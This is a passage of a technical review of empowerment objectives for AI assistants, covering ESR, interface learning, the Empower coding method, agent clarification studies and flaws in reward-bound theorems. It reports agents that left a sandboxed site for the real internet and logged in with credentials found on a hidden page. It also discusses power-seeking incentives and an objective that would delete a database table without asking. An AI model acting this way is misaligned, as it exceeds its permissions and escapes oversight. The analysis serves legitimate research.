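With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed similarly, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Both inference methods failed on all but the easiest version, even though the goal-inference method had a model of the environment.

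This supports the idea that a learned estimate works better than trial runs when there are more things to move. It doesn't test whether the estimate is accurate, because it compares how well the simulated people did rather than comparing estimated empowerment with exact empowerment.

### Cooking with a simulated person

The second test used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes together. The assistant received the game's state as an image. Its partner was a program that other researchers had trained to imitate recordings of human players. The cooks pass ingredients through a narrow space in one kitchen, Cramped Room, and around a ring in another, Coordination Ring.

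| Layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in all three kitchens. The random assistant outscored AvE in all three, and in Cramped Room it beat both AvE and reward inference by a wide margin. Reward inference never beat the random assistant by more than a point.

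The simulated cook scored 69 points in Cramped Room with a random partner. With AvE's assistant, the pair scored almost nothing, so the assistant must have been getting in the way. Training may have made things worse because an assistant that has learned to stand in the wrong place stays there, while a random partner that blocks the cook soon moves away. The scores alone can't confirm this.

ESR should therefore be compared with the random assistant, which it outscored by 32 per cent in Cramped Room, 40 per cent in Coordination Ring and 21 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages. These gains are real but much smaller than the eighteenfold lead over AvE in Cramped Room suggests. It would also help to know how the cook did with a partner that stood still in a corner. If the cook could score 95 that way, even ESR's assistant would be a slight hindrance.

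The scores are also weak evidence about goal inference in general. A method that does no better than random hasn't inferred anything useful, and Laidlaw and colleagues later built a goal-inferring assistant that clearly helped.

In one episode of Coordination Ring, there are two pots, one empty and one nearly full. The ESR assistant waits until the person puts an onion in the empty pot, then adds another onion to the same pot. Filling the nearly full pot would probably have produced a meal sooner, but the assistant is rewarded for making the person's actions matter, so it follows the person's choice of pot.

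### What ESR requires from the person

ESR requires access to the person's actions, which Franzmeyer and colleagues' method did not need. In a video game these actions are button presses, but in a home the assistant would have to infer them from camera images. Myers and colleagues list this as a problem for later work.

The assistant also learns by trial and error with the person present. All the experiments used simulated partners instead of real people, and each training run took five to ten hours on a graphics processor. A real person would have to put up with a clumsy assistant for a long time before it became useful, and would probably change how they behaved in the meantime.

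Myers and colleagues also raise a concern about their assumption that the assistant and the person see the same state. If the assistant can control what it observes, it might increase its estimate of the person's influence by changing its own view of the world without changing the world.

### An interface that learns from its users

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already trained an interface with real people by maximising mutual information. The interface turns a person's signals into a machine's actions. For example, it might use signals from the muscles in someone's arm to move a prosthetic hand. The interface receives no information about what a signal means, what the person wants to do or whether they succeeded.

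The difficulty is that control alone doesn't make an interface easy to use. If someone scrambles the letters on a keyboard, each key still produces its own letter, so the typist has exactly as much influence as before. Reddy and colleagues therefore add a second term. If x is the person's command, s the current state and s′ the next one, their score is

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s).

The first part is meant to measure how intuitive the interface is, assuming that people's commands in a given situation are less random when they know how the interface works. The second part measures influence.

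The sum may not capture this, however. Written out in entropies, it is

[H(x) − H(x | s)] + [H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)] = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The term H(x | s) cancels out, so it cannot penalise confused commands as intended. On a keyboard where each key has its own letter, the change on the screen reveals which key the person pressed, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the score is H(x). Someone who hits keys at random would score higher than a skilled typist, because English uses some letters far more than others, which lowers H(x). The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

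Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, steered simulated robot arms or played Lunar Lander. In four of five data sets, people tended to get better results with higher-scoring interfaces, with a moderate average rank correlation of 0.43. The highest-scoring interface was also the best one in each data set, though each had only a few interfaces.

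At first, the score ranked results backwards on one data set, which came from the 2018 Lunar Lander copilot. The copilot prevents crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, so each command has less influence over the next moment. But a pilot who hasn't crashed has more influence over the rest of the game. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured the effect of a command on the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later, the score correlated positively with the true results. They could discover this only because they had the true results for comparison. They call the choice of delay the main limit on the method's generality, since it requires knowing how soon people expect their commands to take effect.

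Twelve people then moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. After every ten attempts, the program computed the score and chose a new angle to try. In less than half an hour, it found angles that let people reach the targets much faster than random angles did. Across people and angles, the score and the results had a rank correlation of 0.87. For most participants, the program settled on either no rotation or a half turn, which moves the cursor in the opposite direction. People adapt to a half turn fairly easily, and the score has no built-in preference for the normal direction.

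In a final test, the paper's first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. After 200 games, he could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed. The interface had only eight adjustable numbers, the most in any of these experiments, because the person has to make a new set of attempts for every version of the interface the program tries. ESR's neural networks have far more adjustable numbers and were trained with simulated partners.

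### Checking estimates against exact values

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner ran the accuracy test that the ESR experiments lacked. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), they used the same subtraction on written descriptions of small games and compared the estimates with exact values calculated by counting. The games were a 5 × 5 grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the exact values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

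They then reworded the descriptions so that the same position could appear in several phrasings. Counting became less accurate because it treats each phrasing as a new state. Its typical error on the grid was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for the learned estimate. Counting would have the same problem in an assistant that works from camera images, since two pictures of the same kitchen are never identical.

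However, Song and colleagues found that the leftover terms in their version can vary with the state and action, and some of their averages were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. In a customer-service test, weaker models made up invalid commands and received many different error messages. The estimator counted this as influence, which was right in the sense that the commands determined which message came back, but this kind of influence isn't useful to anyone.

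These tests measured an agent's influence over its own future. For an assistant that moves between states, ranking them correctly matters more than calculating exact values, so the correlations are encouraging for ESR. However, they come from environments small enough for exact counting, and the method is meant for larger ones.

### Estimating what a person could do

Like effective empowerment, ESR gives no value to options the person never uses. In October 2026, Ji, Levine and colleagues wrote in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that they knew of no method that could maximise the original empowerment quantity at scale in complex continuous environments. The same month, Garg, Myers and colleagues published a way to estimate that quantity from recordings alone, in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*.

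The method learns 50 skills, which are separate ways of behaving. It trains them to lead to outcomes different enough that an observer could tell from the outcome which skill the agent used. The estimate of empowerment is the mutual information between skill and outcome. With 50 skills, this estimate can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

The program works out where each of these skills would lead by chaining together single recorded steps, without the agent ever trying the skills. This works because where a skill leads from one state depends on where it leads from the next. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the program can learn that C is reachable from A, even though no recording covers the whole route.

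Garg and colleagues estimated control for simulated robots. In a maze, the estimate was highest at the junctions and lowest in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, it fell sharply at the teleporter entrances, where a measure of how widely outcomes vary would have risen. A contrastive method adapted from Song and colleagues' captured the broad pattern in the ordinary maze but was noisy, and three other methods failed. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody can compute the exact values for these environments.

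They used the estimates to help robots explore, and have not yet tried them for assistance. An assistant would need a version for two agents, because what a person can reach depends on how the assistant behaves. The recordings would also have to include options the person hasn't used, because the program penalises skills that stray from the recorded actions. If a person has only used the kitchen door, for example, the program would need recordings of someone else using the other three doors.

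## What does this objective do in a coding assistant?

Coding assistants can avoid the slow trial and error that ESR needs, because language models already predict what a programmer will type next. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (October 2025), Evan Ellis, Vivek Myers and colleagues used these predictions to train a language model that suggests code in an editor. Their method, Empower, trains the model to write the code that nearly anyone would write next and then stop, so that the programmer makes the next real choice.

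The objective is meant to address suggestions that start well and then go too far. For example, an assistant offers a large block of code, the programmer accepts it, and one wrong assumption in the middle takes more time to fix than the block saved.

### Complete the obvious, then stop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Empower starts with a collection of finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and selects some of the code after the cut as the right completion:

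i* = the largest i for which −log₂ π̂(next i tokens | code so far) < η.

Here π̂ is a language model's estimate of the probability, and η is a threshold in bits. The negative logarithm measures how surprising the tokens are and only grows as the completion gets longer, so the rule keeps adding tokens as long as the total surprise stays below η. The assistant then trains on the selected code, and in use it relies on what it learned about where to stop.

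Suppose a program contains a list called `nums`, and the cut comes just after `for i in range(`. The program might continue like this:

| Next token | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Running total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len` | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| `(` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| `nums` | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| `)):` | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| `total` | 0.20 | 2.32 | 2.51 |
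| `+=` | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
| `nums[i]` | 0.80 | 0.32 | 2.99 |
| new line | 0.95 | 0.07 | 3.06 |
| `if` | 0.25 | 2.00 | 5.06 |

With η = 0.32, the completion ends after the first new line, so the assistant finishes the loop's opening line and the person decides what the loop does. With η = 4, the completion runs on to the second new line, so the assistant also decides that the loop adds up the numbers. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones. A threshold of 0.32 allows only completions to which the model assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent. A threshold of 4 allows anything above about 6 per cent, so it can allow completions that aren't obvious.

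The rule limits total surprise, so it can also stop a completion where there is nothing to decide. If every token has a probability of 0.97, the completion ends after 7 tokens with the lower threshold and after about 90 with the higher one.

The model that estimates the probabilities is the assistant before training, and its input is only the code so far, without the problem the program is meant to solve. One problem in the user study asks for a program that prints "Game Over" when a player walks into lava. Without the problem statement, the model can't predict those words with confidence, so the rule may stop just before them and leave the person to copy them out.

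The method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, but in the experiments another language model wrote the training programs. Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, had Google's Gemma-3-27B attempt each one once, and kept the wrong answers too.

### What the threshold has to do with empowerment

Ellis and colleagues treat the next token as the person's action and the later text as its outcome. The person's effective empowerment is then the mutual information between the next token and the later text, given the code so far, and it can't exceed the entropy of the next token. If one token has a 95 per cent chance of coming next and there is only one alternative, that entropy is 0.29 bits, so an assistant that types the token for the person takes away very little of their influence, at most 0.29 bits.

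High entropy doesn't guarantee much influence, though. A programmer might be equally likely to call a variable `total`, `result`, `answer` or `s`. That choice has 2 bits of entropy, but the program does the same thing whichever name they pick. A choice between `<` and `<=` has at most 1 bit and can decide whether the program works. Empower would still stop more readily before the variable name than before the operator.

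If the outcome is the program's text, the chosen name still counts for its full 2 bits, because the text contains it. The name counts for zero bits only if the outcome is what the program does when it runs, which Empower never checks. The threshold actually limits the entropy of the person's next action, the same measure that Franzmeyer and colleagues called immediate choice.

Even that entropy is a rough estimate, because Empower uses the surprise of the one token that appears in the recorded program. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits when the program contains the likely token and 3.32 bits when it contains the other. A poor language model's average surprise is never lower than the true entropy, so on average it makes the assistant stop too early.

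Showing that predictable text carries little empowerment also doesn't show that the assistant increases the person's empowerment. It could do so by bringing the person's next choice closer. Suppose a choice worth 2 bits is five predictable tokens away. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts for 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.18 bits now, and for the full 2 bits once the assistant has typed those five tokens. This argument is reasonable, but unlike ESR's training, Empower's never calculates how much influence the person has after a suggestion. The same rule could also come from telling a language model to stop when it is unsure, without any concept of empowerment.

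### A simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with Gemma-3-27B simulating the person. In each round, the assistant suggested some code. Gemma accepted it, rejected it or declared the program finished, and then added up to ten tokens of its own. A program could take at most 50 rounds and passed only if it met every test.

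The assistants were three smaller models. Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with the same models without training, and with versions that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the same programs to write a fixed number of tokens. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Assistant | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Fine-tuned, 10 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
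| Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |

Empower did much better than every alternative, and the standard errors are only 1 to 2 percentage points. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives an average gain of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline, but the results above don't match that figure. The gains over the 20-token baseline are 107, 151 and 93 per cent, an average of 117. In a second set of results, where Llama-3.3-70B played the person, only one of the three assistants had a gain close to 192 per cent. The abstract of the 2026 conference version no longer gives the figure.

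The second set of results is also less favourable to Empower. When Llama-3.3-70B stood in for the person, the 20-token baseline did worse than the untrained model for all three assistants, so beating that baseline is weaker evidence for Empower. Empower still had the highest success rate in each case, but with Qwen3-8B it solved 21.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 19.8 per cent for the untrained model limited to ten tokens, a difference about the size of the standard error.

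Two rules of the simulation make good suggestions unusually valuable. Gemma could not change code once it was in the program, so accepting one bad line could ruin the attempt. A real programmer would delete the line. Gemma could also write at most 500 tokens without accepting any suggestions. The results don't include Gemma working alone, so they don't show whether any of these assistants was better than having no assistant.

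Ellis and colleagues also wanted to measure the person's effort, since an assistant can help someone solve a problem and still waste their time. They introduced a score called the discounted pass rate. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

Writing a token therefore lowers the score by the same factor as reading five. If a person reads 300 tokens of suggestions and writes 200 of their own, a correct program scores 0.999¹³⁰ ≈ 0.88. If they write all 400 tokens of a program without help, it scores 0.82.

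Empower also had the highest discounted pass rate, at about 15 per cent with Gemma as the person. Its lead comes from solving more problems, not from saving effort on each one. Dividing the discounted rate by the ordinary one gives the average score of a correct program, which is 0.85 to 0.88 with Empower and 0.86 to 0.90 with the untrained assistants. The extra problems that Empower helped to solve may have needed longer programs, which would lower its average.

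### Eighteen programmers

The user study compared two assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B. One used Empower with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer these two versions.

Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, the lava problem or one about a keyboard with unusual keys. They spent 25 minutes on it without help, then restarted it with each assistant for 15 minutes. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant came first.

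| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

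The 78 per cent who preferred Empower were 14 of 18 people (p = 0.015). That p-value is from a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference for Empower. A two-sided test, which checks for a preference either way, would give 0.03, so the result is still fairly unlikely to be chance. The difference in relevance, 11 people against 7, could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

The difference in acceptance rates has a much smaller p-value, 0.0002, but this probably overstates the evidence. A one-sided test gives about that value if it treats all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Those suggestions were shown to only 18 people, and someone who accepts one may be more likely to accept others.

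Although Empower had the higher acceptance rate, people accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 each compared with 21 from the other assistant, which made many more. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people also deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower, about 22 per cent compared with 16 per cent. The clear difference is in the amount of text on the screen, about 9,000 characters per person from Empower and 27,000 from the other assistant.

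That could explain the preference by itself. Unlike Empower, the untrained assistant had no training on contest programs, made longer suggestions, and didn't use the stopping rule. We can't tell from the study which of these differences people disliked. In the simulation, Empower did beat fine-tuned models with fixed suggestion lengths, but its threshold there was 0.32 instead of 4. A study with people would need to compare Empower with a fine-tuned assistant whose suggestions were just as short and frequent.

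The simulated programmer also predicted people's responses poorly. Gemma accepted 67 per cent of suggestions from the Llama assistant trained with Empower, about eight times the rate in the user study. Gemma was instructed not to reject suggestions for being minor or short, whereas real programmers often just keep typing. At an 8 per cent acceptance rate, the assistant would create more work than it saved under the weights used in the discounted pass rate. Reading a suggested token counts as 0.1 units of effort, but each suggested token saves an average of only 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 units of writing effort, assuming that people read everything and that accepted suggestions are of average length. By the same calculation, the other assistant was a larger burden.

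Ellis and colleagues did not report whether participants solved the problem more often or faster with either assistant. This would have been hard to measure, because everyone had spent 25 minutes on the same problem by then. The design suits an assistant that predicts what someone is about to type, since participants already had a plan. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested a different method, *CollabLLM*, which trains a language model with rewards from simulated conversations. In their larger study, with 201 judges, it raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time judges spent by 10.4 per cent.

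### When the agent writes the whole program

Empower's assistant completes a line or two in an editor, but by late 2026, programmers often give a coding agent a whole task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each instruction led to around ten actions and an average of 2,400 words of output.

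People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was done, but 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This is a little like what Empower is meant to produce, where the person chooses and the machine fills in the rest. But we can't tell from the sessions whether people kept the decisions that mattered most to them.

Empower's rule would need changes to work at this scale. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 tokens in one turn, each with a probability of 0.99. The total surprise is about 43 bits, so with a threshold of 4 bits the agent would stop about ten times without reaching a real decision. Stopping is also more disruptive for an agent, which has to ask for something and wait for an answer, than in an editor, where the person keeps typing.

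Counting whole decisions instead of tokens would fix the first problem but leave a more serious one. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database table, and 99 out of 100 people would tell it to go ahead. The entropy of their answer is 0.08 bits, so asking them gives them at most that much influence, however far ahead the agent looks. Asking them to choose between four equally popular button colours would give them 2 bits. An agent that followed the objective would therefore ask about the button and delete the table without asking. Ellis and colleagues propose that agents take actions automatically when a person would predictably take them, but the predictability of a choice doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be.

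Other researchers define a decision by its effect on the finished program. One method, ClarifyGPT, has a language model write several versions of a program and asks about differences in how they behave. This would detect a change from `<` to `<=` but not a change of variable name. But *CONTRA* (2026) finds that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method filters the questions and uses each answer to decide whether to ask another. With all four coding agents tested, it best balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

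*SWE-Clar* (2026), a test of agents that build software for a simulated client, similarly instructs the agent to study the existing code, find the decisions that affect its next step, and avoid sending the client a general questionnaire. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased. It trained a model that solved as many software tasks as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

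All these methods try to find out what the person wants, which Empower was meant to make unnecessary. Agents in everyday use also try to find this out. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

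The person also has to be able to make the decision. Willison (2026), a software developer, reports an argument from a talk by Geoffrey Litt that programmers need to understand an agent's code well enough to keep taking part in the work. If an agent rewrites forty files and then offers a choice between two database designs, a programmer who hasn't followed the changes would be choosing without understanding the options.

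### Measuring an agent's own influence

An agent's actions might reveal where the important decisions are. Song and colleagues checked their estimates of empowerment against exact values in small games, and also applied their method to agents that browse copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. They wanted to find out whether an agent with more influence over what happens next is also better at its tasks.

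Models with higher estimated empowerment mostly earned higher task reward. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.83 and 0.94, though with only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites combined, the correlation fell to 0.39. All of the models, which included GPT-4o and o3, are old by the standards of late 2026.

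Measures of how widely an agent's behaviour varies correlated less with reward. For the entropy of the pages it visited, which is close to what Franzmeyer and colleagues call choice, the correlation was only 0.16. But the empowerment estimate could be high even when an agent failed its tasks. In about 40 per cent of its runs on the copied forum, one failing model went to the real internet, often to the real Reddit, and got a high empowerment score because it reached many new pages.

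In another test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use the shop's administration panel. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored an estimated 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring agents for such jumps, since nobody has to list the important actions in advance. A coding agent could also stop for approval when it expects a jump.

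However, these figures measure the agent's influence, not the user's. An agent that logs in without permission gets the same high score, and an assistant trained to raise that score would learn to collect passwords. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that training an assistant to empower itself would create a general power-seeking agent. Finding the decisions that matter to the user would require an estimate that uses the user's instructions as the actions and the state of the project as the outcome. A typical session has only about four instructions, so this estimate would require recordings of a great many sessions.

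## What is guaranteed about the assisted person's success?

Giving someone more influence helps only if they can use it to get what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents a theorem that a person's average reward has a guaranteed minimum, which rises with their effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues believe this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. But the published proof has a gap, and a small example contradicts the result. A later paper proves a sounder bound, but it too applies to an average over many possible goals, not to any one person's goal.

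### A floor under average reward

The theorem is

√E ≤ (β/e) × J.

E is the person's effective empowerment, and e is about 2.718. β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions, and J is their discounted reward, averaged over the goals they might have and the states they might start in. The proof uses natural logarithms, so E is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Rearranging gives a floor under the average reward:

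J ≥ e√E / β.

If E is 1 nat and β is 10, the floor is 0.27, on a scale where J cannot exceed 1. If β is 20, the floor is 0.14. A more reliable person gets a lower floor, even though they should do better with the same influence. This is because someone with a low β responds only to large differences in reward, so if their actions still depend heavily on their goal, a lot of reward must be at stake. Someone with a high β responds even to tiny differences, so the same amount of information is evidence of less reward.

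Even if the theorem holds, a higher floor doesn't guarantee a higher reward. With β at 10, one assistant might give the person 1 nat of empowerment and another 4 nats, which puts the floors at 0.27 and 0.54. The person could still earn 0.9 with the first assistant and 0.6 with the second, since both rewards are above their floors. So the person may earn much less with the assistant that maximises empowerment than with the one that maximises reward.

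### What the theorem assumes

The theorem needs four conditions:

- **Goals cover all states evenly.** Each possible goal divides one unit of reward among the states, and every division is equally likely. In a house described by four rooms, the broom cupboard is as likely to be someone's favourite as the kitchen.
- **Every state is reachable.** The proof also needs the distant future not to depend on the present, which rules out irreversible events such as an injury or the loss of the only copy of a file.
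- **The person is Boltzmann-rational.** They choose actions according to long-run reward, taking the assistant's behaviour into account, so they must have a good idea of what the assistant will do.
- **The horizon is very long.** The discount factor γ must be "sufficiently large", but the paper gives no figure.

The first condition also fixes the scale of the rewards. If |S| is the number of states and X(s) is the share of the unit that goes to state s, the printed formula gives

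R(s) = (1 − γ)X(s) − 1/|S|.

The mean of these rewards is −γ/|S|, not zero as Myers and colleagues describe it, because the average share is 1/|S|. With four states and a γ of 0.99, the person would lose about 0.25 at each step and about 25 in total. J would then be negative, and the inequality could not hold because √E is never negative. They probably meant R(s) = (1 − γ)(X(s) − 1/|S|), which has a mean of zero.

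### The gap in the proof

The theorem still fails after the formula is corrected. The proof starts from the fact that, over a long enough horizon, a single action stops affecting where the person ends up. The action and the distant future are then related only through the goal. For example, someone who wants to be in the kitchen steps towards it now and is also likely to be there much later. The proof therefore replaces the information that actions give about the future with the information they give about the goal. This information reflects only a correlation, so it doesn't measure how much control the person has over the future.

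Next, the proof bounds how much a Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal about their goal, relates this bound to average reward, and lets γ approach 1. The last step compares only the limits of the inequality's two sides. If E and J both shrink to zero, the comparison is 0 ≤ 0, which doesn't show that the inequality holds at any γ below 1.

The floor can exceed what the person earns even with just two rooms. Suppose a person can choose the next room freely at every step, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. The factor 1 − γ makes the rewards so small that the better choice gains at most 0.01, so the person chooses almost at random and earns about 0.0008 on average. Their actions still determine the next room, and E is about 0.005 nats. The floor is then 2.718 × √0.005 ≈ 0.19, more than 200 times what the person earns.

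A longer horizon widens the gap, because J shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, while √E shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − γ). But if we assume that people become more reliable as the horizon grows, with β rising in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the floor itself falls to zero.

Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to language-model agents under similar assumptions, so their version probably has the same gap. Even a valid lower bound on average reward would not predict which of several models does best on a particular set of tasks.

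### Average and maximum divergence

The 2024 paper also describes empowerment geometrically. Each action leads to a probability distribution over later states, and the person's usual mix of actions leads to an average distribution. Divergence measures how much an action's distribution differs from the average one. Mutual information is the average divergence across actions, weighted by how often the person takes each one. A remark in the paper mistakenly equates mutual information with the largest divergence.

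For example, suppose someone goes to the kitchen nine times in ten and to the garden otherwise, and always gets where they intend to go. The divergence is 0.15 bits for the kitchen and 3.32 bits for the garden. The average, 0.47 bits, is the mutual information. The maximum, 3.32 bits, can't be, because a choice between two places carries at most 1 bit.

Ji and colleagues, who include three researchers from the 2024 paper, prove that the average and the maximum agree when the person chooses with the probabilities that reach the channel's capacity, because every option in use then has the same divergence. In the example, both probabilities are one half and both divergences are 1 bit. The mistake doesn't affect the proof of the theorem or the ESR algorithm, which uses the average. But an assistant that used the maximum would greatly overvalue options the person almost never takes.

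### A sounder bound

Ji and colleagues also prove a new lower bound on reward. An agent has a set of skills, learns its reward function, and picks the skill that earns the most. If I is the mutual information between skills and later states, in nats, then

average reward of the best skill ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8,

so the floor is about half of I. This bound doesn't need a Boltzmann-rational agent or an extremely long horizon. It does need a finite number of states, and each state's reward must be an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of zero. In the standard case, the variance of each draw equals the number of states. The agent must also recognise which skill is best.

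The lower bound is correct but often loose. If the agent can reliably reach four rooms, and only the rooms count as states, the lower bound is 0.69 and the actual average is 2.06. With 100 rooms, the lower bound is 2.3 and the actual average is about 25.

More mutual information doesn't guarantee more reward, either. Ji and colleagues compare a starting point from which the agent can reliably reach either of two rooms with one from which it can less reliably reach any of three. Suppose the less reliable one takes the agent to the chosen room 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 10 per cent of the time. Its mutual information is 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two reliable rooms. If the rooms' values all come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the agent can expect a reward of 0.59 from the three rooms and 0.56 from the two, so the starting point with less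 empowerment is slightly better.

In Ji and colleagues' version, the chosen room comes up 77 per cent of the time, and the three rooms are better than the two only because their values have a wider spread. When the chosen room comes up 80 per cent of the time, the three rooms are better even with the same spread.

### Distinctions nobody cares about

Both bounds depend on which states the designer counts as different. Suppose a person has access to one room, and an assistant can either unlock three more or install a lamp with 64 brightness settings. The person wants to reach the kitchen, one of the locked rooms, and doesn't care about the lamp.

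| What the state records | Unlock three rooms | Install the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The person's room | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The person's room and the lamp's brightness | 2 bits | 6 bits |

With the more detailed description, an assistant that maximises empowerment installs the lamp. If a smoother dimmer had 1,024 brightness settings and a sensor could distinguish them all, the lamp's score would rise to 10 bits, although nothing would change for the person.

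Assuming evenly spread goals doesn't solve this, because the description also determines what the possible goals are. Four rooms and 64 settings make 256 states, and each has its own random reward. The average then includes hypothetical people who want to be in the kitchen at setting 41 but want to avoid it at setting 42. A bound on this average can be correct but irrelevant to anyone who just wants to reach the kitchen, whatever the setting.

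Ji and colleagues partly deal with this by adjusting the variance of the rewards. Splitting a state in two then leaves the distribution of total reward unchanged, as long as the agent lands in each half equally often no matter what it does. Distinctions the agent can't control therefore add nothing. But the agent can control a lamp setting, so the setting still counts as potentially valuable under the bound.

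In a continuous environment, an agent can have any number of skills whose outcomes barely differ. Suppose 1,024 skills each take an agent to a different point, all within a centimetre of the same spot. Together they provide about 10 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 unit per metre, the rewards of any two skills differ by at most 0.02 units.

A large choice can also be worthless when the states are few and clearly different. Someone who can reliably reach any of 1,024 rooms but only wants to get out of the hall gains nothing from choosing between them, because every room is equally good. Ji and colleagues prove that when goals favour some differences between states over others, the floor on the person's success depends on the difference that matters least. If people don't care about one of the differences at all, the floor is zero.

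### Why extra options are often valuable

The theorem that Franzmeyer and colleagues use to support their method avoids mutual information altogether. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which of two actions would be optimal for more reward functions. Consider a map where a left turn leads to room L and a right turn leads to a junction with rooms A and B. The agent stays in the room it reaches, and only its long-run average reward counts. If the rooms are worth 10, 5 and 1, there are six ways to assign those values:

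| Room L | Room A | Room B | Better turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Left |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Right |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | Right |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Turning right is better in four of the six cases for any three different values. Turner and colleagues use "most reward functions" in this sense. They group reward functions that differ only in which state gets which value, and count within each group. The right turn contains a copy of the left one, as the theorem requires, because swapping L and A turns the future on the left into one of the futures on the right. The right turn also offers B.

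One definition of a state's power is the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward the agent could obtain from there. If room values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Going from one room to two raises this average from 0.50 to 0.67, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by only 0.001. Empowerment rises by 1 bit in both cases. An assistant that maximises empowerment could therefore put as much effort into adding someone's 513th to 1,024th options as into adding their second.

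Empowerment can also miss options along the way. Suppose one person can choose between two places for lunch and then between two places for dinner. A second person has the same places to choose from, but their choice of lunch determines where they have dinner. Both have 1 bit of empowerment at lunchtime and 1 bit at dinnertime, though the first has more control over the day. Turner and colleagues give a similar abstract example, and their measure gives the first person more power under most reward functions.

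Even their measure doesn't always favour the action most likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one action leads to three possible endings and the other leads more directly to two of them. The first gives the agent more power (0.75 compared with 0.67), but the second is optimal with probability two thirds, because the first is a detour unless the agent's goal is the extra ending.

### From an agent's own options to someone else's

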